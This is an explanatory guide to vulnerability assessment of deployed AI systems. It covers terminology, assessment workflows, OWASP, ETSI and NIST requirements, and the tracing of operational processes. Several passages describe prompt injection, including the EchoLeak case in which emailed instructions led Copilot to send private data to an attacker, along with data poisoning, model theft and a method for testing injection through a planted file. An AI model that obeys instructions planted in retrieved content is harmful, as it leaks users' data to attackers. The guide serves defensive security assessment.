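# Vulnerability assessment of AI systems: process, network, infrastructure and expertise

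## What a vulnerability assessment of an AI deployment covers

A vulnerability assessment of an AI deployment is a planned search for weaknesses in a working AI system and in the organisation that runs it. The deployment includes the trained model in use and the software, data, machines, connections and people that keep it running. The assessor can be one person or a team, from inside or outside the organisation. Each finding in the assessor's report records one weakness, the evidence for it and its likely effect. The organisation uses the ranked findings to decide what to fix first.

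Vulnerability assessment is much older than today's AI. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three ways to gather evidence. An assessor can test something by running it under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do, examine it by reading its settings, logs or documentation, or interview the people who look after it. All three work on an AI deployment, though with a language model there are some unfamiliar things to test and ask about.

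### The parts of a deployment

For example, a company might give its staff a document assistant, a chat window for questions about the firm's contracts, policies and correspondence. An employee in purchasing opens the user interface, a page in her browser, and asks how much notice the company must give its cleaning contractor. The request goes first to a gateway, a program that checks who she is, limits how many requests she can send and passes on the acceptable ones.

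The orchestration software sits behind the gateway and links the model to data, other programs and automated workflows. It searches the document store, which holds the company's files in searchable form, for passages that look relevant. It combines those passages with the employee's question and the developers' standing instructions, then sends the whole text to the inference server, the software that runs the model and answers requests. The inference server loads the model weights, a large file of numbers set during training that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

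If the employee had also asked the assistant to send the notice, the orchestration software would have called a connected tool, the mail system. An AI system that can act through tools as well as produce text is an agent. Tools require credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access), and orchestration software often stores them. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, says that agents "often hold elevated credentials". Whoever takes control of an agent may therefore be able to move on to other systems.

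The programs that handle a question also write logs, which can contain the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Confidential text can therefore end up in logs that nobody thinks of as a document store. Finally, the assessment covers the administrators and developers, the manager who decides which files go into the store, and the employee who asked the question.

Few companies run all of these parts themselves. If this company rents its model from a vendor, the inference server and the weights are in someone else's data centre, which the company's assessor usually cannot inspect. She then has to judge the vendor by its contract, its documents and its answers to her questions.

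### Vulnerability, exposure, threat and risk

Suppose the company runs its own inference server, and the server answers any request without asking for a password. The missing password check is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) borrows its definition from CERT, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. CERT defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Those conditions can come from a bug, a careless setting, or two sound programs that interact unexpectedly.

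Exposure means that outsiders can reach a system. If the company's server has an address on the open internet, it is exposed as well as vulnerable. A bank's public chatbot is exposed by design and may have no vulnerabilities. A threat is a person, group or event that could do the harm, such as criminals who scan the internet for open servers. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its size, which here means how likely such a group is to find the server and what the company would lose if they did. The same missing password on an isolated test machine with no company documents carries far less risk, so an assessor cannot rank findings by technical severity alone.

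Some papers use these terms differently. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) follows an international standard that defines "exposure" as the possibility that a particular attack will exploit a vulnerability. It also counts anything that potentially endangers a system as an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "incident" only for events that have already led to harm, loss or a broken policy, and uses "flaw" as the broadest term. Readers comparing counts of "AI incidents" from different databases should check the definitions first.

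### Assessment, penetration test, red teaming and audit

The open inference server also illustrates the differences between four activities that people often confuse. In a vulnerability assessment, the assessor searches broadly, records the server with her other findings, and ranks them all. A penetration tester tries to prove that a way in works. He sends the server a request from outside, gets an answer without a password, documents it and stops.

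A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as obtaining the terms of a planned acquisition, and pursues it by whatever route looks best. That route might be the open server, or it might be a forged email to someone in the legal department, in which case the red team could succeed without noticing the server. An auditor checks the deployment against stated requirements. She reports a breach if the company's rules require a password on every internal service, but the company can pass its audit with the server open if the rules don't cover inference servers.

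In practice the activities overlap. Scarfone and colleagues treat penetration testing as one technique within an assessment, useful for validating weaknesses that a scan or review has suggested. They treat checking a control against requirements as one purpose an assessment can serve. They recommend combining techniques because no single one gives a full picture. AI developers have added to the confusion over terms, since they often use "red teaming" to mean trying many prompts on a model to draw out forbidden answers. When a vendor says it has red-teamed its model in that sense, a customer learns very little about the gateway, document store and credentials that the customer has put around it.

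### Catalogued flaws and attacks on the model

For ordinary software, an assessor can use two public tools. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number. The number lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or above counts as critical. Once an assessor knows which version of an inference server a company runs, she can look up its known flaws and make a rough first ranking the same day.

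Three attacks on the model itself come up often in this field. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a web page, file or email that the model will read later. NCSC-IE cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known in 2025. An attacker could email a target instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer one of the target's questions, it would collect private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers. The target did not have to click on anything. Similarly, anyone who can get a file into the document assistant's document store can try to give the model instructions.

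Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in the data a model learns from. NCSC-IE gives the early example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users flooded it with abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abusive messages too.

Model theft means copying a model without its owner's consent. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a thief can either copy the weights file or send the model a great many queries and train a new model on the answers. These two methods require largely different defences, since tight file permissions do nothing against a customer who sends a million queries. Practitioners tend to group them together because the loss is the same.

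### The four areas

It is convenient to split the work of an assessment into four areas, each with its own question.

- **Process:** who does what, and when? Someone has to approve a new source of documents, install updates and respond when the assistant leaks something.
- **Network:** who can reach the system, and from where?
- **Infrastructure:** what does it run on? This takes in the servers, the software, the model files and the credentials.
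- **Expertise:** who understands it well enough to run it safely and to notice when something is wrong?

Tests of the model itself run alongside this assessment. The division into process, network, infrastructure and expertise is practical and does not come from a standard. The closest official list is from Scarfone and colleagues, who name host, system, network, procedure and person as things that can be assessed. Other guides divide the subject differently. NCSC-IE, for example, groups its risk scenarios by the stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

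One weakness often spans several areas. The missing password on the inference server is an infrastructure finding, and the open internet address is a network finding. The assessor may then learn that an engineer set up the server for a two-week trial and nobody was assigned to take it down, which is a process failure. If the engineer assumed the software came with a password already set, there is also a gap in expertise. A company that fixes only the password is likely to have the same problem on its next server.

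### Why ordinary security assessment needs extending

Most of the document assistant is conventional software, and a conventional assessment will find many of its flaws. In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, a research centre at Georgetown University and another at Stanford held a workshop on how far conventional methods apply to the rest. The participants included security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Musser and colleagues wrote up the discussion, including several ways in which weaknesses in AI differ from ordinary software flaws.

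Many vulnerabilities in AI systems arise from the interaction of training data with the training algorithm, so developers struggle to predict them before training is complete, and nobody can test every possible input afterwards. Repairing one may require expensive retraining and reduce the model's performance on benign inputs, and sometimes no repair is feasible. A vulnerability can also be short-lived or limited to certain copies of a model, because an organisation may update its model continually or run many slightly different copies. An attack or repair that works on one version may not work on another. It can also be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. For example, wearing sunglasses can degrade a facial recognition system's performance, but few people would call that an attack.

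Musser and colleagues expected organisations to leave systems with known weaknesses online more often as a result, and to put more effort into limiting the damage than into removing the cause. NCSC-IE adds that new weaknesses can appear after launch as models change and meet new data, so one assessment before launch is not enough.

The workshop's participants still judged that CVE, CVSS and the established procedure for disclosing flaws to vendors were "likely broad enough for managing many types of AI vulnerabilities", and saw no reason to create separate processes. They attached conditions, including more training for security teams and active experiments in extending the existing methods.

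Bieringer and colleagues took the opposite view and called adapting existing processes "doomed to fail". A typical CVE record describes a defect in one product, which its maker can fix, but attacks on models tend to work against whole classes of model. Recording that one more chatbot is open to prompt injection therefore adds almost nothing. They argue that it would be more useful to record which weaknesses attackers exploit. Disclosure customs give vendors time to fix a flaw before publication, which makes little sense when no fix exists. Outsiders often cannot reproduce a flaw, because the owner keeps the model and its data secret. They would prefer organisations to share harmful inputs in batches, with an independent body overseeing reporting.

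These are good objections when applied to the behaviour of models. They are much weaker for flaws in the software around a model, where the paper itself grants that CVE is relevant. Most of the AI-related records in the catalogue concern that software. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 records (1.57%) related to AI, and two thirds of those described traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. Only 0.52% of all records concerned attacks on the AI itself. These figures reflect what people report to CVE, which is a poor guide to what exists, because researchers will not submit a weakness if they believe the catalogue has no place for it.

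The people who run the CVE catalogue have been making much the same distinction. The CVE Board (2025) minutes for October describe a working group's draft playbook on when a weakness in an AI product should get a CVE number. The group found most problems in the applications built on models and few in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned data look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition. OpenAI (2025) now issues CVE numbers for technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. Prompt injection is listed in a sister catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration, where CWE (2024) recommends trying known injection techniques on a system and adapting them to it.

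So the workshop was largely right about the software, and the extension it asked for is under way but patchy. CVSS version 3.1, still in common use, cannot properly express attacks that run up a company's bill by flooding its model with prompts or that trap an agent in a loop of tool calls. Assessors have to approximate, and quite different attacks get similar scores. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) expects version 4.0 to ease this problem. Vendors' arrangements for reporting flaws are weaker still. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

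The reporting channels that do exist are rarely compatible. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and found that most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or the product through which the reporter had used it. Working with CERT and with MITRE, the non-profit that helps run CVE, they developed a common form that can send one report to several recipients. Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who worked on the form, had also signed the "doomed to fail" paper.

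The use of AI to find flaws adds a newer strain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the security engineer Jerry Gamblin had counted 18,247 new CVE records for 2026 by April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings in AI-written reports. Speakers also stressed that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not show whether a given organisation should fix it first.

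For the company with the document assistant, a scan against the CVE catalogue can cover much of its conventional software but will reveal almost nothing about whether a planted file can make the assistant leak a contract. The assessor has to test for that separately and report it as a finding, even though it has no CVE number. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, which succeeds the one from NIST (2025) and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST intends the draft to inform later guides on assessing the security of such systems.

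## How an assessment is carried out, from scope to report

Sandia National Laboratories, a research centre that works for the US nuclear security agency, has published a workflow for assessing systems that contain a machine learning model. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), a slide presentation, sets it out, and the journal paper *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail. The workflow follows the usual steps of a red-team exercise and adds what a trained model requires. Assessors agree the goal and scope, staff the team, gather documents, work out how the system fits together, assess it for weaknesses, try to exploit them, analyse the impact and write the report. They can return to an earlier step whenever a later one reveals a gap.

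Most of Sandia's example attacks involve image classifiers, so parts of the workflow only loosely fit a document assistant built on a rented language model, though the order of the steps still suits it well.

### Goal, scope and written authorisation

An assessment starts with a high-level description of the system and a meeting. Specialists in machine learning, and in attacks on it, discuss with the stakeholders (the people who own the system or depend on it) what an attacker might want and what would happen if he got it. The stakeholders then rate each concern. At the company with the document assistant, the legal department might rate a leak about an acquisition highest, while purchasing might worry more about wrong answers on notice periods.

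By the end of this stage, the team has the rated concerns, a boundary around the system and a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what access he starts with. If those assumptions cover only outsiders without an account, nobody will check what a disgruntled employee could get the assistant to retrieve. They should also cover a wider range of motives than usual. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary assessments often overlook attackers who want to slow an AI system down, flood it with false alarms or make its answers less accurate, and who may not want to steal anything.

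When a scope is wrong, it is usually too narrow. For example, a company orders a test of "the chatbot" and the assessor tests the chat window, while the document store, the logs and the mail connection fall outside the contract. Smith tells assessors to note, even at this stage, which risks remain if the company withholds part of the system.

The agreed scope then goes into a written authorisation. Smith and colleagues mention only that the team should establish "rules of engagement". The older NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues treats these rules as a document that authorises testers to carry out defined activities without asking each time. Without such a document, it can be a crime to send a request to someone else's server to see whether it checks passwords. The document should name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and anything off limits. It also needs a telephone number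 to call if something breaks, a rule for storing and deleting any confidential text the team sees, and the signature of someone with authority over the systems.

Authorisation is harder to arrange when the company rents its model, because the company cannot authorise an attack on its vendor's servers. The assessor must also get the vendor's permission or stay within whatever testing the vendor's terms allow. If the assistant is an agent that can send mail, a test prompt might make it actually give notice to the cleaning contractor, so the authorisation should specify whether the tools are live or replaced by dummies. It should also cap spending, since vendors commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes and an automated test can send a lot.

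### The team and the documents

Smith and colleagues want the team to include people who understand the machine learning, the attacks on it and the domain in which the organisation uses the system. Smith adds the developer and a stakeholder as possible members. A developer saves the others days of guesswork, but she should not judge whether her own design is sound. A more basic problem arises when the whole team comes from one profession, because network specialists may not look inside the model and machine learning researchers may never check who can log in to the machine it runs on.

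Before testing the system, the team collects the design documents, interviews developers about anything those documents leave out, and searches public sources for known ways to subvert the same type of model. This matters more than for ordinary software because many decisions leave little trace in the finished system. For example, an assessor could query a deployed assistant for a week without learning which folders the developers kept out of the document store, or why. The specialists then list the risks they suspect and rate each one, keeping this list separate from the stakeholders' concerns for now.

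Documents usually describe the planned system, so they leave out things like an inference server that an engineer set up for a two-week trial.

### Discovery and the inventory of AI assets

Discovery is the first contact with the running system. The team looks for touch points, the places where someone could affect the model or its output: the route that data takes to the model, the configuration files, the storage and the programs that receive the answers. In Smith's process, the team also checks whether the system contains a machine learning component, and where, because suppliers do not always disclose how their products work and a feature sold as AI may turn out to be a set of fixed rules.

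The assessor compares what she finds with the organisation's inventory of AI assets, if it has one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, requires a comprehensive inventory that includes the connections and dependencies between assets. For the document assistant, a useful inventory would list:

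- the model, its exact version and its supplier
- the inference server and the orchestration software, with their versions
- each source of documents, and who may add to it
- the developers' standing instructions to the model
- each connected tool, and the credentials that give access to it
- the places where logs accumulate
- a named owner for every item.

Mismatches in either direction between the asset list and the network are worth recording. A listed asset that nobody can find may be a copy of the model weights on a disk that someone sold. An unlisted asset on the network may be a forgotten trial server or shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without approval or a security review.

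Discovery tends to fail when the assessor scans only the addresses the company gave her, since the company already knows about those systems. Even a thorough scan of the office network will miss an employee who pastes contracts into a public chatbot on a personal laptop. The assessor is more likely to find this by checking expense claims and having a friendly conversation with staff.

### Three strands of assessment

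Once the team has identified the touch points, it looks for weaknesses along three strands and plans how to test each one. Smith and colleagues expect a conventional cyber assessment of the wider system to run alongside this work.

The part of the assessment on model attacks covers inputs crafted to cause errors, poisoned training data, theft of the model or its data, and misuse. The team cannot try every attack, so it selects them based on the threat model and how much access the attacker is assumed to have.

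The cybersecurity strand covers the infrastructure around the model. The team checks software libraries for known flaws and looks for ways to subvert the model without specially crafted inputs. An intruder could replace the saved model file, change part of it, alter a setting such as the threshold at which the system acts, or tamper with incoming data. In the document assistant, an intruder could edit the standing instructions directly instead of smuggling in new ones. Smith and Ingram consider such attacks often more practical than the mathematical ones that dominate the academic literature, provided the attacker has already gained access to the system.

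The performance strand is the least familiar to security people. The team compares the training data with the data the system receives in real use, reviews the source code and, where possible, independently retrains and evaluates the model. It also checks whether the developers know and have documented the model's limits. These checks matter for security because, as Smith and Ingram point out, an attacker may want to make a model less accurate, so the organisation needs to know how accurate it was to begin with. One could fairly class them as quality control too, since none of them requires an attacker. Accuracy also declines without any attack when the data a system receives becomes less like the data it was trained on. A company that keeps 200 questions with known answers from its contracts, and runs them after every update, will at least notice that something has changed.

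The strands are most useful when the people working on them talk to each other. Suppose the cybersecurity specialist finds that any employee can add files to the document store. A colleague can design a test that uses a planted file, and another team member can measure how often the file changes the AI system's answers. Teams that work and report separately will easily miss the connection, and each may rate its own part of the problem as minor.

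### Exploitation testing

The team now carries out its plans and records the effects on the model and on whatever depends on its output. For the planted file, a tester might write a harmless instruction telling the assistant to include an odd phrase in its answer. The tester adds the file to the store, asks an ordinary question from another account and looks for the phrase. Smith judges attacks on a model by how easy, stealthy and feasible they are, and by how much they affect the system's analysis.

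Smith and colleagues want the final report to include enough detail for someone else to reproduce the test. This takes more care with a language model, because the same input can produce different answers. The tester should record the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes. Even one success in fifty attempts is a finding. If all fifty fail, the attack is less likely to work, but it could still succeed for someone who tries five thousand times.

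Many test results do not apply to the live system because the team tested a copy, which may run a different model version, hold invented documents or lack the live system's permissions. Testers also stop too soon. They get the model to produce a forbidden sentence but do not check whether the same trick would open a confidential file.

### Impact analysis and the report

The assessors then meet the stakeholders again and match each technical risk with the concerns from the opening meeting. They add columns to the combined list for each risk's effect on the system and on the work the system supports. Some risks will match none of the original concerns, and the stakeholders have to decide how much those risks matter.

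The conversation can change a finding's importance considerably. The specialists may rate the planted file as an easy attack, but the purchasing department might reply that a lawyer checks every notice before it goes out, so a wrong notice period would do little damage. If the same trick can draw out the terms of an acquisition, the legal department will consider it much more serious. An assessor who skips the meeting and copies her technical ratings into the report misses these facts, which no scoring method can supply.

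The final report sets out the steps taken, the findings and the recommended remedies. It must also record what the team did not evaluate, an instruction Smith repeats on his slide about exploitation testing. To show how much can be missing, Smith and colleagues list the materials an assessor might want and grade how much each strand of the assessment needs them, from optional to critical. The team cannot do satisfactory work without the critical items. For the cybersecurity strand, these are the deployed model component, the other system components and the operating environment. For attacks on the model, they are the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model. For the performance strand, they are both sets of data and the source code.

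A company that rents its model typically has none of the items that are critical to the last two strands. An assessor can still learn a good deal about a language model by sending it prompts, so Sandia's grading is too strict here if taken literally, because it would make both strands impossible. But she cannot rule out poisoning if the vendor keeps the training data secret. If her report doesn't mention poisoning, most readers will assume that she checked for it and found none. In their rating scheme for model performance, Smith and colleagues treat data that the organisation does not provide for evaluation as a sign of high risk in itself.

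The report should also briefly state the reason for each gap, since the remedies differ. The company can fix a lack of time with money and a lack of access with a better contract. If nobody yet has a reliable method for the test, the company may have to accept the uncertainty or use the system for less sensitive work.

### Five kinds of evidence

Scarfone and colleagues' three ways of gathering evidence (testing, examining and interviewing) break down further in practice. Suppose the question is whether the inference server requires a password. From weakest to strongest, the assessor could have:

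1. An interview: the engineer tells her that it does.
2. A document: the design specifies a password.
3. A configuration: the server's settings file has the password check switched on.
4. A scan: a scanning program finds the server on the network and gets a login request in reply.
5. A test: she sends a question without a password, and the server refuses to answer.

This ranking is a rule of thumb, not from a standard. The steps are ranked this way because each one removes a possible source of error. The engineer may be thinking of a different server, and the design may be two years old. The settings file may be correct while the running program still uses the settings it started with. Scanners recognise patterns, so they miss what their makers did not anticipate.

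Smith and Ingram describe a vulnerability in Keras, a software library for building models, that a scan would miss if it checked only the installed version. Old releases could run malicious code hidden in a model file. Newer releases have a safe mode, but they still load the old, vulnerable code when the model file comes from an old release.

Tests have limits too. The refused question shows only that the server rejected one request from one place on one afternoon. A settings file can be better evidence of how the server treats all its accounts. A successful test proves more than a failed one, because an answer without a password confirms the weakness, while a refusal doesn't rule out that another address on the same machine would have answered.

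The order can change completely for questions about people. A scan can't show whether anyone would notice a strange answer on a Sunday night. A rehearsal gives the best evidence of that, and a frank interview with whoever is on call gives the next best.

Marking each conclusion with the kind of evidence behind it, as in "password required (interview)" or "password required (test)", helps readers distinguish what the assessor was told from what she tested. A conflict between two kinds of evidence is usually a finding, even if the system turns out to be safe, because somebody in the organisation believes something false about it.

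### What newer methods add

Sandia's two descriptions of the workflow, both from 2023, do not cover prompt injection, document retrieval or agents. Much of the newer material on these topics comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 1.0 of OWASP's AI testing guide dates from November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide divides its tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, lists some of the tests, including infrastructure tests for tampering with supplied models, resource exhaustion and plugins that exceed their set limits, and data tests for leaks of training data and of information the system handles while running.

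OWASP's *AI security testing* describes a cycle much like Sandia's but adds a final step in which the tester repeats the test after the repair. This is good practice for ordinary software and close to essential for a model, because a developer may try to fix a prompt injection by blocking one wording, and the same request in other words may still get through. The steps are the same for agents, but the tester also has to cover the tools, the orchestration software, the channels between agents and anything an agent retains during a session. OWASP has testers begin by listing these and the trust boundaries, the points where information crosses from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. In the document assistant, one boundary lies between the files that any employee can add and the text that the model reads.

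OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more like a catalogue. Version 1.0 has 191 checkable requirements in 12 chapters, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Each requirement has one of three levels. The lowest is for all AI systems, the middle one for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the highest for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends aiming for at least the middle level in most live systems, and that level would suit an assistant that reads contracts. A companion wiki gives audit steps for each requirement, the evidence to collect and the weak points of the available tools.

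OWASP says that the catalogue is neither a governance framework nor a method for assessing risk. An assessor who relied on it alone would learn a lot about servers and prompts but little about who approves a new document source or whether the staff are competent. The catalogue works well as a source of individual checks within the Sandia workflow, which supplies the order of work and the discussion of impact.

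### What the assessor measures against

A finding is easier to defend when it cites a requirement the organisation has agreed to meet. Three sets of published requirements are relevant in 2026, and they are at very different stages of completion.

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, is the finished one. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 after consulting the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Like other European standards, it binds a company only when a law or contract refers to it.

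The standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. Each principle contains provisions, and the assessor has to distinguish requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". For example, the organisation that runs a system must test it before putting it into use, but the standard only recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. ETSI also assigns provisions to roles. The company with the document assistant is a "system operator" because it runs the assistant, and it is also a "developer" if it built or adapted the system. The assessor needs to establish the company's roles early because developers have many more obligations. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for checking conformance.

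NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is older, broader and voluntary. It describes 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome, with notes on what AI changes. They do this separately for protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. An assessor of a deployment mostly needs the part on protecting AI systems. There, keeping an inventory of data and its origins has priority 1, partly because unexplained changes to data can be a sign of poisoning. Identifying and recording vulnerabilities also has priority 1. Choosing and tracking responses to risk has priority 3, with the note that standard cybersecurity practices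 apply. Megas and colleagues stress that priority 3 outcomes still matter, and they call setting priorities subjective.

The profile is unfinished. NIST published it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent vocabulary and the stability of the profile over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST then scheduled working sessions to refine the profile, starting on 28 April with topics that included the wording of the priorities (NIST, 2026). In August, NIST's page for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's (2026) report on an earlier workshop still listed the profile as a draft. Anyone who uses the profile should state which version they used.

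NIST's control overlays are further behind. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of developers. By 20 October 2026, NIST had released a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline for predictive models (January 2026), but no public draft of any overlay. The company's document assistant falls under generative assistants, so the company has nothing more specific than the concept paper to work from.

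The project's name changed that October from COSAiS to COSIS, to comply with the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" ("Super Intelligence") in federal usage. In these federal documents, SI includes ordinary office chatbots, although "superintelligence" generally means AI far more capable than any person. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so an assessor needs to search its website for both terms.

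ETSI reports that it has mapped its standard to NIST's profile. Neither body organises its requirements by process, network, infrastructure and expertise, so the matching below is approximate. It leaves out provisions that apply to all four categories.

| Area | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Govern; risk assessment (Identify); Respond; Recover | Asset inventory (5.2.1-1); incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5); updates (5.4.1); disposal (5.5.1) |
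| Network | Data flows (Identify); protection of networks (Protect); monitoring (Detect) | Connections between assets (5.2.1-1); access to programming interfaces (5.2.2-1 and 5.2.2-2) |
| Infrastructure | Access control, data security and platform security (Protect); supply chain (Govern) | Minimal permissions (5.1.2-6); separate development environments (5.2.2-3); supply chain (5.2.3); logs (5.4.2) |
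| Expertise | Roles and responsibilities (Govern); awareness and training (Protect) | Training suited to each role (5.1.1); human oversight (5.1.4); independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) |

ETSI's coverage is weakest in the network row. It requires access controls but has no provision specifically about which parts of a system outsiders can reach. An assessor who worked only from the ETSI list could overlook the open inference server's internet address.

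### The argument over checklists

An assessor can use any of these documents as a checklist, marking each requirement as met or not met. Security people disagree about how useful this is.

The main advantage of assessing against a fixed list is that the results are comparable. Two assessors who follow the same list should reach similar answers, and a company can compare its results from year to year or between vendors. OWASP suggests using its requirements in procurement for this purpose. A list also helps prevent assessors from testing only what interests them. Without one, a skilled tester may spend a week on an elaborate prompt injection and never check whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave.

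The main complaint about checklists is that they reward paperwork. For example, ETSI's provisions require an organisation to log what the system and its users do, but only recommend that it analyse the logs. A company could therefore meet every logging requirement without anyone ever opening the logs. Smith similarly distinguishes testing a system against its requirements from carrying out a cyber assessment, which looks for vulnerabilities even in a system that meets them all.

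Writing better checklists, as their defenders might suggest, helps but does not remove this problem. OWASP tries to write each requirement as something to verify, yet a company that replaced its agents' credentials once every five years would satisfy the wording of the requirement to do so on a defined schedule.

A more practical approach is to record the type of evidence behind every tick. For example, ETSI requires organisations to create, test and maintain a plan for AI incidents. The assessor can write "document" after seeing the plan, or "test" after watching staff rehearse it. This takes a few seconds per item and makes it much easier to spot policies that nobody has read.

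The results of a checklist also go out of date when the system keeps changing. ETSI (2026) said that point-in-time audits "are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that evolve through updates and retraining, and it published a specification for automated, continuing checks. This counts against annual checklists but favours checklists in general, because a computer can run a fixed set of checks every night, which would be too expensive to have a human expert do.

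None of these replies answers the objection that a list contains only the weaknesses its writers thought of. New ways of attacking language models appear often enough for this to matter. The assessor should therefore use a list for coverage and comparison, set aside some time to search without one, and report the two results separately. A system can score 190 out of 191 and still have a serious weakness, such as an inference server with no password.

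## Assessing the processes for running an AI system

Every organisation that runs an AI system has tasks it must repeat, such as approving a new source of documents or closing the accounts of people who leave. Many write these processes down, and an assessor can read them in an afternoon. To find out whether people follow them, she can use process tracing. She picks one real event and follows it from start to finish, asking at each step for the record it should have left.

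Suppose an engineer who helped build the document assistant left the company in May. The assessor finds her last day in the personnel records, then checks when each of her means of access to the system was revoked. The personnel system automatically closed her company account that evening. Her separate login at the model vendor stayed open for three weeks, until someone in accounting queried the monthly charge. In November, a key she created for the orchestration software to call the model still works.

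The written procedure covers people's accounts, but this key belongs to a program, so the engineer may still have a working key even though everyone followed the procedure. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) calls such accounts and keys "non-human identities". In IBM's yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach, fewer than half were actively securing them. The assessor should report the gap in the procedure and give the key as her evidence, because if she reports only the active key, the company will cancel it without fixing the procedure.

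Assessors should choose the events to trace themselves from a raw list, such as all staff departures in the past year, because managers tend to pick tidy examples. Tracing from an approval to the change shows whether approved work was done. To catch changes that nobody approved, assessors have to start from the running system and look for the approval. An intact trail shows only that the process worked once, so difficult cases are more informative, such as a contractor who left halfway through a project or a change made on the Friday before a holiday.

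### Ownership and approval

The assessor asks who is responsible for the assistant's security and who approved its use. She asks to see the dated approval and a list of the risks the approver accepted. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends making one person responsible for the security of both the AI system and the organisation as a whole. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance is for organisations that use their own machines or a private cloud to run AI built by someone else. It does not cover companies that only use a service someone else runs, but most of its governance advice applies to them too.

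When several departments share a system, often no one person is clearly responsible for it. At the company, the legal department bought the assistant, the IT department runs the gateway and an outside firm set up the orchestration software. The assessor asks each of them separately who could switch the assistant off tonight. She records a finding if they give three different names, or if they all name a committee that meets monthly, since it could not act that quickly.

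An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the legal director approves an assistant for supplier contracts in January, and by October someone has added personnel files to its document store. The assessor can catch this by comparing the approval with the sources the assistant searches today. She should also check whether the approver has ever refused a request or attached a condition. An approver who has accepted forty requests without asking a question may not be reading them.

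### Unapproved tools

Shadow AI is hard to assess because the people who know about it have a reason to keep quiet. The assessor is trying to find out which tools staff use and what they put into them. Besides expense claims and conversations, she can use records of connections from the office network to well-known AI services, lists of browser extensions, and an anonymous questionnaire. She should promise not to report individuals, because staff will stop answering honestly after the first reprimand.

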